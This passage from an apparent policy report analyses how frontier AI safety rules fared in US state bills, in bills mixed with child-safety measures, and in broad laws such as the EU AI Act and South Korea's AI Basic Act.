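| California SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier rules, public computing cluster | AI safety groups, some leading researchers | Vetoed | Lost |
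| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier rules, plans for the cluster | AI safety groups, Anthropic | Law | Kept, without audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier rules | AI safety groups | Law | Rewritten to match California's |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier rules | OpenAI, Anthropic, Secure AI Project | Law | Kept, with audits |
| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | Frontier and child-safety rules | Anthropic | Sponsor moved to SB 315 | Similar duties passed in SB 315 |
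| Utah H.B. 286 (2026) | Frontier and child-safety rules | Child-safety groups, bereaved parents | No final vote | Lost |
| Tennessee HB 1898 (2026) | Frontier and child-safety rules | Secure AI Project, mostly Republican sponsors | Passed the House, died in the Senate | Removed before the House vote |
| Nebraska LB 1083 (2026) | Frontier and child-safety rules | Attorney general's office, family and church groups | Postponed indefinitely | Removed in committee |
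| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | Chatbot, hiring, layoff and other rules, frontier whistleblowers | Governor, after a compromise | Law | Whistleblower protection |

### Frontier rules by themselves

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was much stricter than the laws that followed it. Its early version required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. If they couldn't, they needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down completely. They also had to certify their compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury. Wiener later dropped the office and the perjury penalty, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The final text still required a shutdown capability, yearly outside audits and reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

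Anthropic had asked for some of these changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, although it contained nothing on performers' voices or likenesses. This suggests that a frontier bill can sometimes gain support from a group outside the AI field without including provisions on that group's own issues.

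Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he complained that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which is also aimed at the largest models, so the message is weak evidence that he wanted a broader bill. The important difference between the two bills was probably in the duties, since SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and no general duty of reasonable care.

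SB 53 grew during the session, which is unusual for a frontier bill. It began with whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. Wiener added the publication and reporting duties in July 2025, after experts whom Newsom had convened recommended more transparency. The bill's text that summer also required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

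New York's governor made larger changes to the RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote. An early version required outside audits. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to be nearly identical to California's law, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. It also requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them,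 the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

There is no clear evidence that anyone traded support for these three bills, or changes to their text, for concessions on other AI bills. Newsom signed deepfake and chatbot laws in the same two years, but the publicly known bargaining over the frontier bills concerned the duties and penalties in those bills.

Other narrow bills have done worse. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, Massachusetts' S. 2630 copies California's text, while Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to the original RAISE Act but adds an outside auditor. Neither had become law by July 2026, when Illinois became only the third state with a frontier law of this kind. A bill about one subject can also lose its main provision. Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed private organisations to verify AI systems, but the legislature reduced it to a study.

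### Utah's H.B. 286

Representative Doug Fiefia drafted H.B. 286 with help from AI experts and child-safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The announcement also reports 90% support among Utah voters, but that figure warrants some caution because it comes from the bill's promoters.

The public safety plan in H.B. 286 was close to California's framework, and the child protection plan had to cover similar steps for harm to minors. The substitute text in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) applies both plans only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up running a companion chatbot on another company's model would have had no duties under the bill. Applying both plans to the same companies made them fit together, but it left out some of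 the products that worry parents most. Fiefia had a separate bill for those products, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act.

On 12 February the White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda in a one-sentence memo to Utah's Senate majority leader, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, then had the bill set aside and that it never received a final vote.

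House Speaker Mike Schultz gave the clearest explanation when he said he understood the White House's concerns about states legislating on national security, but that the House would "for sure" go ahead with the chatbot bill, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026). His comments suggest that the child-protection rules failed because they were in the same bill as the frontier rules. ParentsRISE!, a group whose members include parents who lost children to online harms, pleaded with state leaders in a letter to move the mixed bill forward. In this case families did defend a bill with frontier rules, but the bill also included a child protection plan, so we can't tell from their letter whether they would have defended the public safety plan alone.

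KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that the chatbot bill passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell three votes short in the Senate. Separating child safety from frontier rules therefore didn't produce a child-safety law either. The legislature did pass an AI bill that session on provenance (records of how digital content was made), according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

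### Tennessee and Nebraska drop the frontier half

LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that Tennessee's bill had 15 Republican sponsors and one Democratic sponsor, and that three House panels approved it with no votes against. Unlike Utah's bill, it used separate tests for frontier developers and chatbot companies.

Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes bills like Tennessee's, told a state advisory council in April that the White House had reviewed the Tennessee bill and its sponsors had incorporated the feedback. He argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions for state laws because it dealt with children and transparency and didn't dictate how companies build models, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). The trade group NetChoice replied that the child-safety exception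 did not cover the public safety plans or the duty to disclose catastrophic risks. NetChoice wanted the bill to fail, but its reading of the exception is hard to dispute.

On 16 April the House voted 92–1 to replace the bill's text. The new version deleted the public safety plan and kept child-safety plans for chatbot companies with over a million monthly users and at least $25 million in revenue, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026). The House then passed the bill 94–0. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency* (2026), an AI-written summary of an earlier Senate hearing, reports that the sponsor told colleagues the White House had suggested narrowing the bill. The summary is a weak source, but it is consistent with Doris's account.

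Dropping the frontier rules did not get the rest of the bill passed. The Senate sent its version back to committee the day before the House vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists that version as dead on 24 April. Tennessee's legislature also replaced the restrictions in a separate bill on children's chatbots with an order for a study.

Nobody testified against Nebraska's LB 1083, and its supporters included the attorney general's office, the Secure AI Project, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tanya Storer, told the hearing that it complied with President Trump's order because the order lets states protect minors, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. However, only half the bill dealt with protecting minors.

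The committee then voted 7–0 to replace the entire text with another senator's chatbot bill. The new text would have required chatbot companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit and keep minors away from humanlike features. The committee gave no reason in the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026). The substitute went further than Storer's bill in regulating chatbots, so the members weren't just looking for the mildest option. They may have thought catastrophic risk was too remote, or a matter for the federal government. The full legislature never passed the substitute, and LB 1083 was indefinitely postponed in April, according to LegiList's *LB 1083* (2026).

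Nebraska did enact chatbot rules that month. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) combines a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act with a law on the privacy of farm data, which a strictly enforced single-subject rule might not allow. A bill with the same name as the chatbot act had come before the committee on the same day as Storer's, with support from the state's technology association. The governor had asked for the farm-data bill, and the committee's chairman introduced it. Bundling probably helped a measure that industry accepted and the committee liked, as it did in the congressional cases, but the bundle did not include the frontier rules.

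### Illinois separates the subjects

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's mixed bill in Illinois, SB 3261, had the same title as Tennessee's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. It required safety and child protection plans, incident reports, and an outside auditor. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill on liability for catastrophes that had no child-safety provisions. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was very weak and unlikely to pass.

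After two long hearings on nearly fifty AI bills, and private negotiations that included OpenAI and Anthropic, Edly-Allen moved her support to a frontier-only bill, SB 315. According to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), she attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. She didn't say whose red lines they were. They may have been OpenAI's, since it backed SB 315 but had not backed the mixed bill, but other companies and legislators also took part, and Anthropic supported both bills.

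Senate Democrats presented SB 315 as part of a package of eight separate bills. SB 316, for example, would make chatbot companies detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service, and other bills covered school data, rent-setting software and ticket bots. All eight passed the Senate, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The package resembles the parallel bills Leicht proposed for Congress. Senate Democrats could campaign on the whole set, while an opponent of one bill had no reason to vote against another.

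SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards, and that a coalition of AI start-ups called audits too expensive. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency agency contributed to amendments that clarified who could act as an auditor, made clear that the bill created no civil liability, and delayed the audits until 2028. The House passed the bill 110–0, according to Capitol News Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech, who had written the House's own mixed bill, sponsored it there.

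Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York had both considered audits but enacted their laws without them. Illinois could present the rest of its bill as a copy of those two laws, so its legislators had only one large new duty to debate.

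### Connecticut's broad law

Connecticut is the only state where a mixed bill became law. SB 5 has 39 sections, whose subjects include companion chatbots, hiring software, social media, provenance data and notices of AI-related layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The bill followed three years of work and a veto threat. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) describes it as a compromise with Governor Ned Lamont.

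Its frontier section protects whistleblowers by barring developers from adopting policies or contracts that let them punish staff who report dangers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). This is useful because an employee may know about a problem long before any regulator does. But it does less than the framework California requires developers to publish, which lets outsiders check a company's conduct even if no employee comes forward.

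Lamont had resisted broad AI regulation for years, and a separate frontier bill would have needed his signature too, so it would be wrong to conclude that the other 38 sections displaced stronger frontier rules. The package may have helped the whistleblower section become law, since few governors would veto a long-negotiated bill over a clause that affects a handful of companies, most of them in California.

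### Does mixing explain the results?

Three of the four frontier-only bills in the table became law, compared with one of the five mixed bills, whose frontier section was thin. All three frontier-only laws came from states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers. Among the states with mixed bills, Utah and Tennessee were under Republican control, and Nebraska had a Republican governor and a Republican majority in its officially nonpartisan legislature. The table can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of party, because it includes no frontier-only bills from Republican states.

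Other evidence points to party politics, and especially White House opposition, as the main obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that AI bills of many kinds were stalling in Republican states by March 2026. Florida's speaker preferred to leave the subject to federal regulators, even though the state's Republican governor wanted new laws. Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote Texas' AI law, told Bloomberg Government that the parties disagree over whether to regulate what AI could theoretically do or particular uses that everyone rejects. A frontier rule plainly regulates what AI could theoretically do. If Fiefia had proposed his public safety plan alone, the White House would still have opposed it, and it would have lacked the support of grieving parents.

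Sponsors may also have mixed the subjects because they expected opposition. Storer cited child safety as the reason her bill complied with the President's order, and Doris made a similar argument in Tennessee. The selection problem in Krutz's figures therefore applies here too, and mixed bills may fail more often even if mixing helps them.

Illinois offers a better comparison because the state, session and sponsor were the same. The mixed bill was stuck, while the frontier-only bill passed almost unanimously. But the negotiators changed more than the number of subjects, and OpenAI's support came with the new text. The comparison still suggests that the child-safety rules made the frontier rules harder to pass in Illinois, perhaps by losing them the support of a large company or of the legislators who listened to it.

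Illinois and Tennessee started with bills of the same title. Illinois legislators took up the frontier rules and moved child safety elsewhere, while Tennessee's House kept child safety and deleted the frontier rules. The outcome depended on what each state's leaders would accept. Illinois's Democratic leaders were negotiating with AI companies that wanted a common state standard, and Tennessee's Republican leaders wanted to avoid a fight with the President.

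Mixing does seem to have made the frontier rules easier to drop. When legislators remove the frontier text from a frontier-only bill, they have little left to vote for, and must kill the bill or order a study, as Virginia did. Tennessee legislators could remove it from their mixed bill and still vote 94–0 to protect children. Leicht feared the same would happen to frontier clauses in Congress. The extra subject won the frontier rules friendly hearings and unanimous committee votes, so the first premise of the case for combining held up fairly well. But the case also depended on the frontier text surviving the bargaining intact, which it did not.

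Separate bills also lost important clauses, and the governors were responsible for much of that. After Newsom's veto, Wiener returned with a bill that relied on disclosure, and Hochul replaced New York's stronger text with California's. Keeping the bills narrow may have helped them become law, but it didn't preserve the ban on dangerous releases or the duty of reasonable care.

Industry opposition explains only some of the outcomes. The largest developers fought SB 1047 and supported SB 315, and both outcomes matched their positions. But TechNet objected unsuccessfully to the Illinois audits, and Nebraska's LB 1083 lost its whole text after a hearing with no opponents. Companies can lobby in private, so the lack of opponents at the hearing doesn't prove that they accepted the bill.

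Nine bills are too few for a statistical test to mean much, and their outcomes aren't independent. Four of the five mixed bills shared a design, and all five came up in the same year under the same hostile administration. If Newsom had also vetoed SB 53, New York and Illinois would have had no successful law to copy, and the record of separate bills might look very different.

The most useful new case would be a frontier-only bill in a Republican state. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. If he introduces the public safety plan and the child protection plan separately, and the White House opposes only the public safety plan, Utah's legislators will have to decide on each plan without using the other to justify their decision.

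## Comprehensive AI laws compared with frontier-only laws

A comprehensive law, such as the EU's AI Act, covers uses of AI ranging from hiring software to medical devices, with stricter duties where the risk is greater. A frontier-only law, such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, applies only to developers of the most capable models. American bills that add other subjects to frontier rules usually add only a few.

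Comprehensive AI laws and frontier-only laws can both include rules on catastrophic risk. Five things matter in comparing them: how likely the law is to pass, how precisely its duties fit frontier models, what the regulator knows, how easily officials can update the rules, and what happens to the frontier duties when legislators reopen the law. The European Union has the longest record on all five.

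### How models entered a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law for the EU's single market. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, required transparency for some others and added no requirements for the rest. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that a general-purpose model is hard to classify this way because it has no specific purpose by which to judge its risk.

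The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, first tried to fit general-purpose AI systems into the AI Act's existing categories. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), it applied the high-risk requirements to any such system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. Screening job applicants is one such purpose, and someone might use almost any chatbot for it, so this test would have covered many systems for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In June 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular, the European Parliament adopted a position that gave "foundation models" separate duties, whatever their eventual use. The final act calls them general-purpose AI models and gives them their own chapter.

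### The dispute of late 2023

Parliament and the Council settle most EU laws in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. By autumn 2023 the negotiators were moving towards stricter rules for more powerful models. But at a Council working group on 9 November, several governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*.

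France and Germany led the opposition, arguing that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that when he left the room he would have given the law a 0% or 10% chance of passing (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*). Later that month, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper (Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions.

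These three countries have nearly half of the EU's population. Four governments can block a law in the Council if they represent more than 35% of that population, so the three needed only one more ally to block the Act. The Commission responded with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

The last round of talks began on 6 December and took about 36 hours of negotiation. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that negotiators had provisional terms on models by early the next morning. Policing took longer, with Parliament wanting more prohibitions and the governments wanting more exemptions for their security forces (Henning, *The Member States’ Wish List*). Parliament eventually gave up the full ban on live biometric surveillance it had voted for in June (Biometric Update,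 *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*).

Negotiators settled the rules on models before those on policing, which counts against a simple trade in which Parliament gave way on policing to save the model rules. But the talks were secret and nothing was final until the whole text was agreed, so a looser connection is possible.

In the compromise on models, Parliament kept binding duties with fines, and the governments that had wanted codes of conduct got codes of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. Open-source developers were exempt from most of the obligations, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). In March 2024 Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46.

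Being part of a broader law probably helped the frontier duties pass. By November 2023 the EU institutions had worked on the act for two and a half years, and a European election was due the following June. Governments that blocked the model rules risked losing the rest of the act too. The three largest countries would also have opposed a separate bill on models, but blocking it would not have put any other rules at risk.

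The model rules nearly caused the whole package to fail in Brussels, whereas Leicht fears that Congress would quietly drop such rules. The Council couldn't simply remove the model rules because they had a determined defender in Parliament, which had to approve the final text.

### What the act requires of frontier developers

The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power, using criteria such as its size and number of business users. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk and includes serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

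Developers of these models must do four things under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for a written framework from companies, much like the one California requires. It lists four risks that companies must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

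The Commission has started to use the AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. One would want a frontier regulator to ask these questions. But the Commission hasn't yet fined a developer or removed a model over these issues, so the act's stronger enforcement powers are still untested.

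### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before all of the EU AI Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the act to simplify compliance. The high-risk rules were the urgent problem. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise those companies.

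Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026, but they disagreed about how the act should fit with existing product-safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. One proposal would have taken AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery largely out of the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that the governments refused. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May that did this only for machinery, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

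The table gives the main changes in the final text, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Part of the act | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | Delayed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | Delayed the rules from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Moved it to machinery law, where the Commission must add matching safety rules |
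| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Banned AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on frontier models | Left them unchanged |
| Codes of practice for models | Removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act |
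| AI Office | Gave it sole supervision of more AI systems, and called for adequate resources |

The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It covers systems built to make such images, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December.

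A popular rule on deepfakes became law together with a delay that more than forty civil-society groups had opposed. The combination resembles the White House's offer of child-safety and deepfake rules in exchange for preemption. The deepfake ban may have made the delay easier to vote for, although legislators already had a strong reason to accept the delay because of the missing standards.

The 2026 changes to the EU AI Act left the frontier duties almost unchanged. TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* notes that critics would complain about how much of the act's structure remained. The frontier duties probably survived partly because they already applied and developers had a finished code to follow, while the high-risk rules still depended on standards that were not yet available. A frontier-only law might have survived 2026 equally well, but legislators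 would have had less reason to reopen it.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. If others agree, legislators may reopen the act again before the new deadlines, and they could then also amend the chapter on models.

### South Korea's broad law and small fines

South Korea's National Assembly combined 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, when 260 of the 264 members present voted for it. The act took effect in January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry through support for data centres, training and research.

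Its regulatory part has three main elements. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces. Providers of "high-impact" AI, used in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, must manage its risks and arrange human oversight. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report on this work to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the computing threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

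The safety duty became law with hardly any opposition. A separate frontier bill might have met more, because the country is eager to build its own large models. But the duty is only a few lines long, and the act's penalties were designed for a law that mostly regulates ordinary businesses. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a company that spends billions on training. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

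South Korea's case therefore shows that a broad law can weaken its frontier clause without removing it. Legislators chose penalties suited to a start-up that left off a required label, and applied the same penalties to the largest developers. This weakness is easy to miss when counting how many laws have frontier clauses.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, contained a new consumer privacy law, a tribunal for privacy cases and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI act targeted "high-impact" systems, and in late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amending it to cover general-purpose systems as well. The act had no compute threshold and was never a frontier law in California's sense.

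Many critics wanted the AI part split off. The Speaker of the House of Commons allowed a separate vote on it at second reading, when members vote on a bill's principle, but the whole bill then went to one committee. The committee began with the privacy clauses and was still debating them in autumn 2024. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session, and every unfinished government bill lapsed.

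Of these cases, C-27 comes closest to AI rules being held up by a dispute over something else. But the AI part had serious problems of its own, including late amendments and complaints that the government had consulted too few people, and a separate AI bill could easily have been unfinished in January 2025 too. The combination didn't help the privacy reform either, since it died along with the AI rules.

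The United Kingdom first planned a frontier-only law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, said that ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation. No bill followed that year, and in 2025 ministers reportedly delayed the legislation, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

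Meanwhile, the House of Lords was using an unrelated data bill to fight the government over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission. The bill went back and forth between the two houses until June 2025. Ministers then talked of a more comprehensive AI bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. By the end of 2025 they had published neither the narrow bill nor the comprehensive one.

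The same manifesto sentence also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and that ban became law in 2025 as part of the data bill. The frontier AI promise wasn't included in a bill like that, and once ministers had combined it with copyright, safety rules had to wait for a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries. But the narrow bill had already been delayed for months before ministers widened it, so copyright can't explain the whole delay.

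### The five points compared

The cases support a clear preference for one kind of law on only some of the five points.

| Point | Horizontal law | Frontier-only law | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | Passed in the EU and South Korea, failed in Canada | Passed in three American states, never introduced in the UK | Neither |
| Precision of duties | Good in the EU's separate chapter on models, thin in South Korea | Usually good, because the law has no other subject | Frontier-only |
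| Regulator's expertise | A specialist office in the EU, with many other tasks | Often no specialist regulator in the states | The EU's horizontal law |
| Ease of updating | The Commission can change thresholds and guidance | Depends on the powers the law grants | The EU's horizontal law |
| Exposure when reopened | Disputes about other subjects can reopen the law | Fewer reasons to reopen it | Frontier-only, in principle |

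**Precision.** The EU got precise duties by including what is nearly a frontier law in its horizontal act. But the act is still partly a product law. It applies to models that companies place on the market, and Gstrein and colleagues note that its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping. A developer might therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before the duties clearly apply. SB 53, by contrast, requires summaries of the risks from internal use. Another limit, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is that the act's systemic-risk rules cover models and not AI systems in general. Many frontier-only laws have the same limit, so it doesn't result from the act's breadth.

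A broad law can justify a larger regulator and give its staff more expertise. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can enter business premises, demand documents and order companies to explain how their AI works. Inspectors who learn how a company runs its chatbot will probably understand its models better.

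But those inspectors will be busy. The AI Office must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to look into a system, and it will receive complaints about nude images or biased software more often than warnings about biological weapons. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

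A government can build AI expertise without a broad AI law, or any AI law. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 without statutory powers. It depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily, but a frontier-only law could require them to.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It can revise its guidelines even more easily. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of ESM3, a protein-design model. ESM3 could matter for biological risk, but the guidelines partly define general-purpose models by their ability to produce language. The Commission could remove that requirement on its own, or add an exception for models with a wide range of abilities in one field.

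This flexibility comes from the powers legislators gave the Commission. A frontier-only law could grant the same powers, though the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

Including frontier duties in a comprehensive law may expose them to disputes over other rules, but it may also draw lobbying away from them. Legislators reopened the EU act because of problems with high-risk systems, and a dispute over lifts and toys then delayed the deal. Negotiators could have used the chapter on models as a bargaining chip at any point in those months. However, companies that wanted lighter regulation had easier targets than the frontier duties. In a frontier-only law, those duties would be the only target, as they were when governors weakened the American state bills. One reopening is too little evidence to say which effect is stronger, particularly since the duties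 had been in force for less than a year when the deal was reached.

### Why Congress is different

A government with a parliamentary majority rarely needs to add subjects to a bill to win votes. Labour had a majority of more than 170 seats, enough to pass a narrow frontier bill, but it lacked the will and later the parliamentary time. The Canadian government had no majority, so it needed support from other parties and risked a sudden end to the session. Neither government faced anything like the US Senate's 60-vote threshold.

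EU bargaining is closer to bargaining in Congress, since a law needs broad support from governments and a majority in a Parliament with many parties. But normally only the Commission can propose a law, so a member of the European Parliament can't attach frontier rules to an unrelated budget bill at the last moment. Members can add related subjects to a proposal that is already moving, as Parliament did with AI models in 2023. The Commission also takes part in the negotiations throughout and can offer compromises, as it did in November 2023. House and Senate leaders have no neutral drafter to do this when they assemble a package.

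European legislators were also regulating mostly foreign firms, since most frontier developers are American. Even so, concern for a single French start-up helped turn governments against the rules on AI models. Congress would be regulating domestic employers that are also large political donors, and a broad AI law would give them more clauses to bargain over.

The EU's success is therefore weak evidence of whether a broad bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, but its drafting is easier to borrow. A sponsor in Congress whose bill becomes part of a package could still ask for a separate frontier title, with its own penalties and an agency that can raise or lower the thresholds. Of these features, South Korea's law had only a threshold set by decree.

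## Whether passing other AI laws reduces pressure for frontier rules

The EU put hiring software and frontier models into one act. American legislatures more often pass AI rules one subject at a time, and popular subjects such as deepfakes and child protection tend to go first. Supporters of frontier rules disagree about whether this order makes frontier rules harder to pass.

The pressure-relief claim is that once a legislature has passed laws on deepfakes, elections or child safety, voters and legislators feel they have dealt with AI, so frontier rules become less likely than if those laws had failed. No one can observe what the same legislature would have done if those laws had failed, and a frontier bill that fails after a deepfake law passes might have failed anyway. The effect could also be milder, with the frontier bill passing in a weaker form.

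### What an earlier law might do

People who make the claim often fail to distinguish between three explanations that would produce different evidence. The table also includes the opposite view, that early laws make frontier rules easier to pass.

| Explanation | Who changes course | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied demand | Voters | Support for frontier rules falls after another AI law passes |
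| Used-up time | Committee chairs and floor leaders | A frontier bill waits while other AI bills advance |
| Political cover | A governor or legislator who dislikes the frontier bill | That person rejects it and points to the other AI laws |
| Head start | Officials, legislative staff and campaigners | Later frontier bills draw on existing offices, allies and legal precedents |

Passing other AI laws could reduce pressure for frontier rules mainly if that pressure comes from voters' general unease about AI. A parent who wants something done about chatbots may stop following AI bills once a chatbot law passes, but someone who wants audits because a model might help build a weapon still has reason to follow those bills.

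Rival bills take up most of their legislative time before they pass, as child safety did when Senator Ted Cruz cancelled his committee's session on AI. A child-safety bill that repeatedly falls just short of passing could keep taking up time every year. Enacting it would end that, but wouldn't recover the time already spent, and a state legislature that sits for only a few months may have no days left.

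Signing other AI bills gives a governor political cover to veto a frontier bill, even if no voters change their minds. When someone asks what he has done about AI, he can point to the bills he signed.

An early law also changes what the parties can trade. In the three-bloc example, suppose a scandal gets child-safety duties passed by themselves. Bloc B now has what it wanted and would vote against audits, so bloc A loses the package that would have given it 4 points. But bloc C can no longer trade for B's vote on preemption, a deal that would have left A at −7. Neither audits nor preemption can pass, separately or together, and A ends at −1. If one of the two deals would otherwise have passed, the early law leaves A better off on average unless A's chance of being the one to make a deal with B was above 6 in 11 (about 55%). The numbers are invented, but the example shows that frontier advocates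 may gain when a popular bill passes without their rules.

### Mild measures and strong ones

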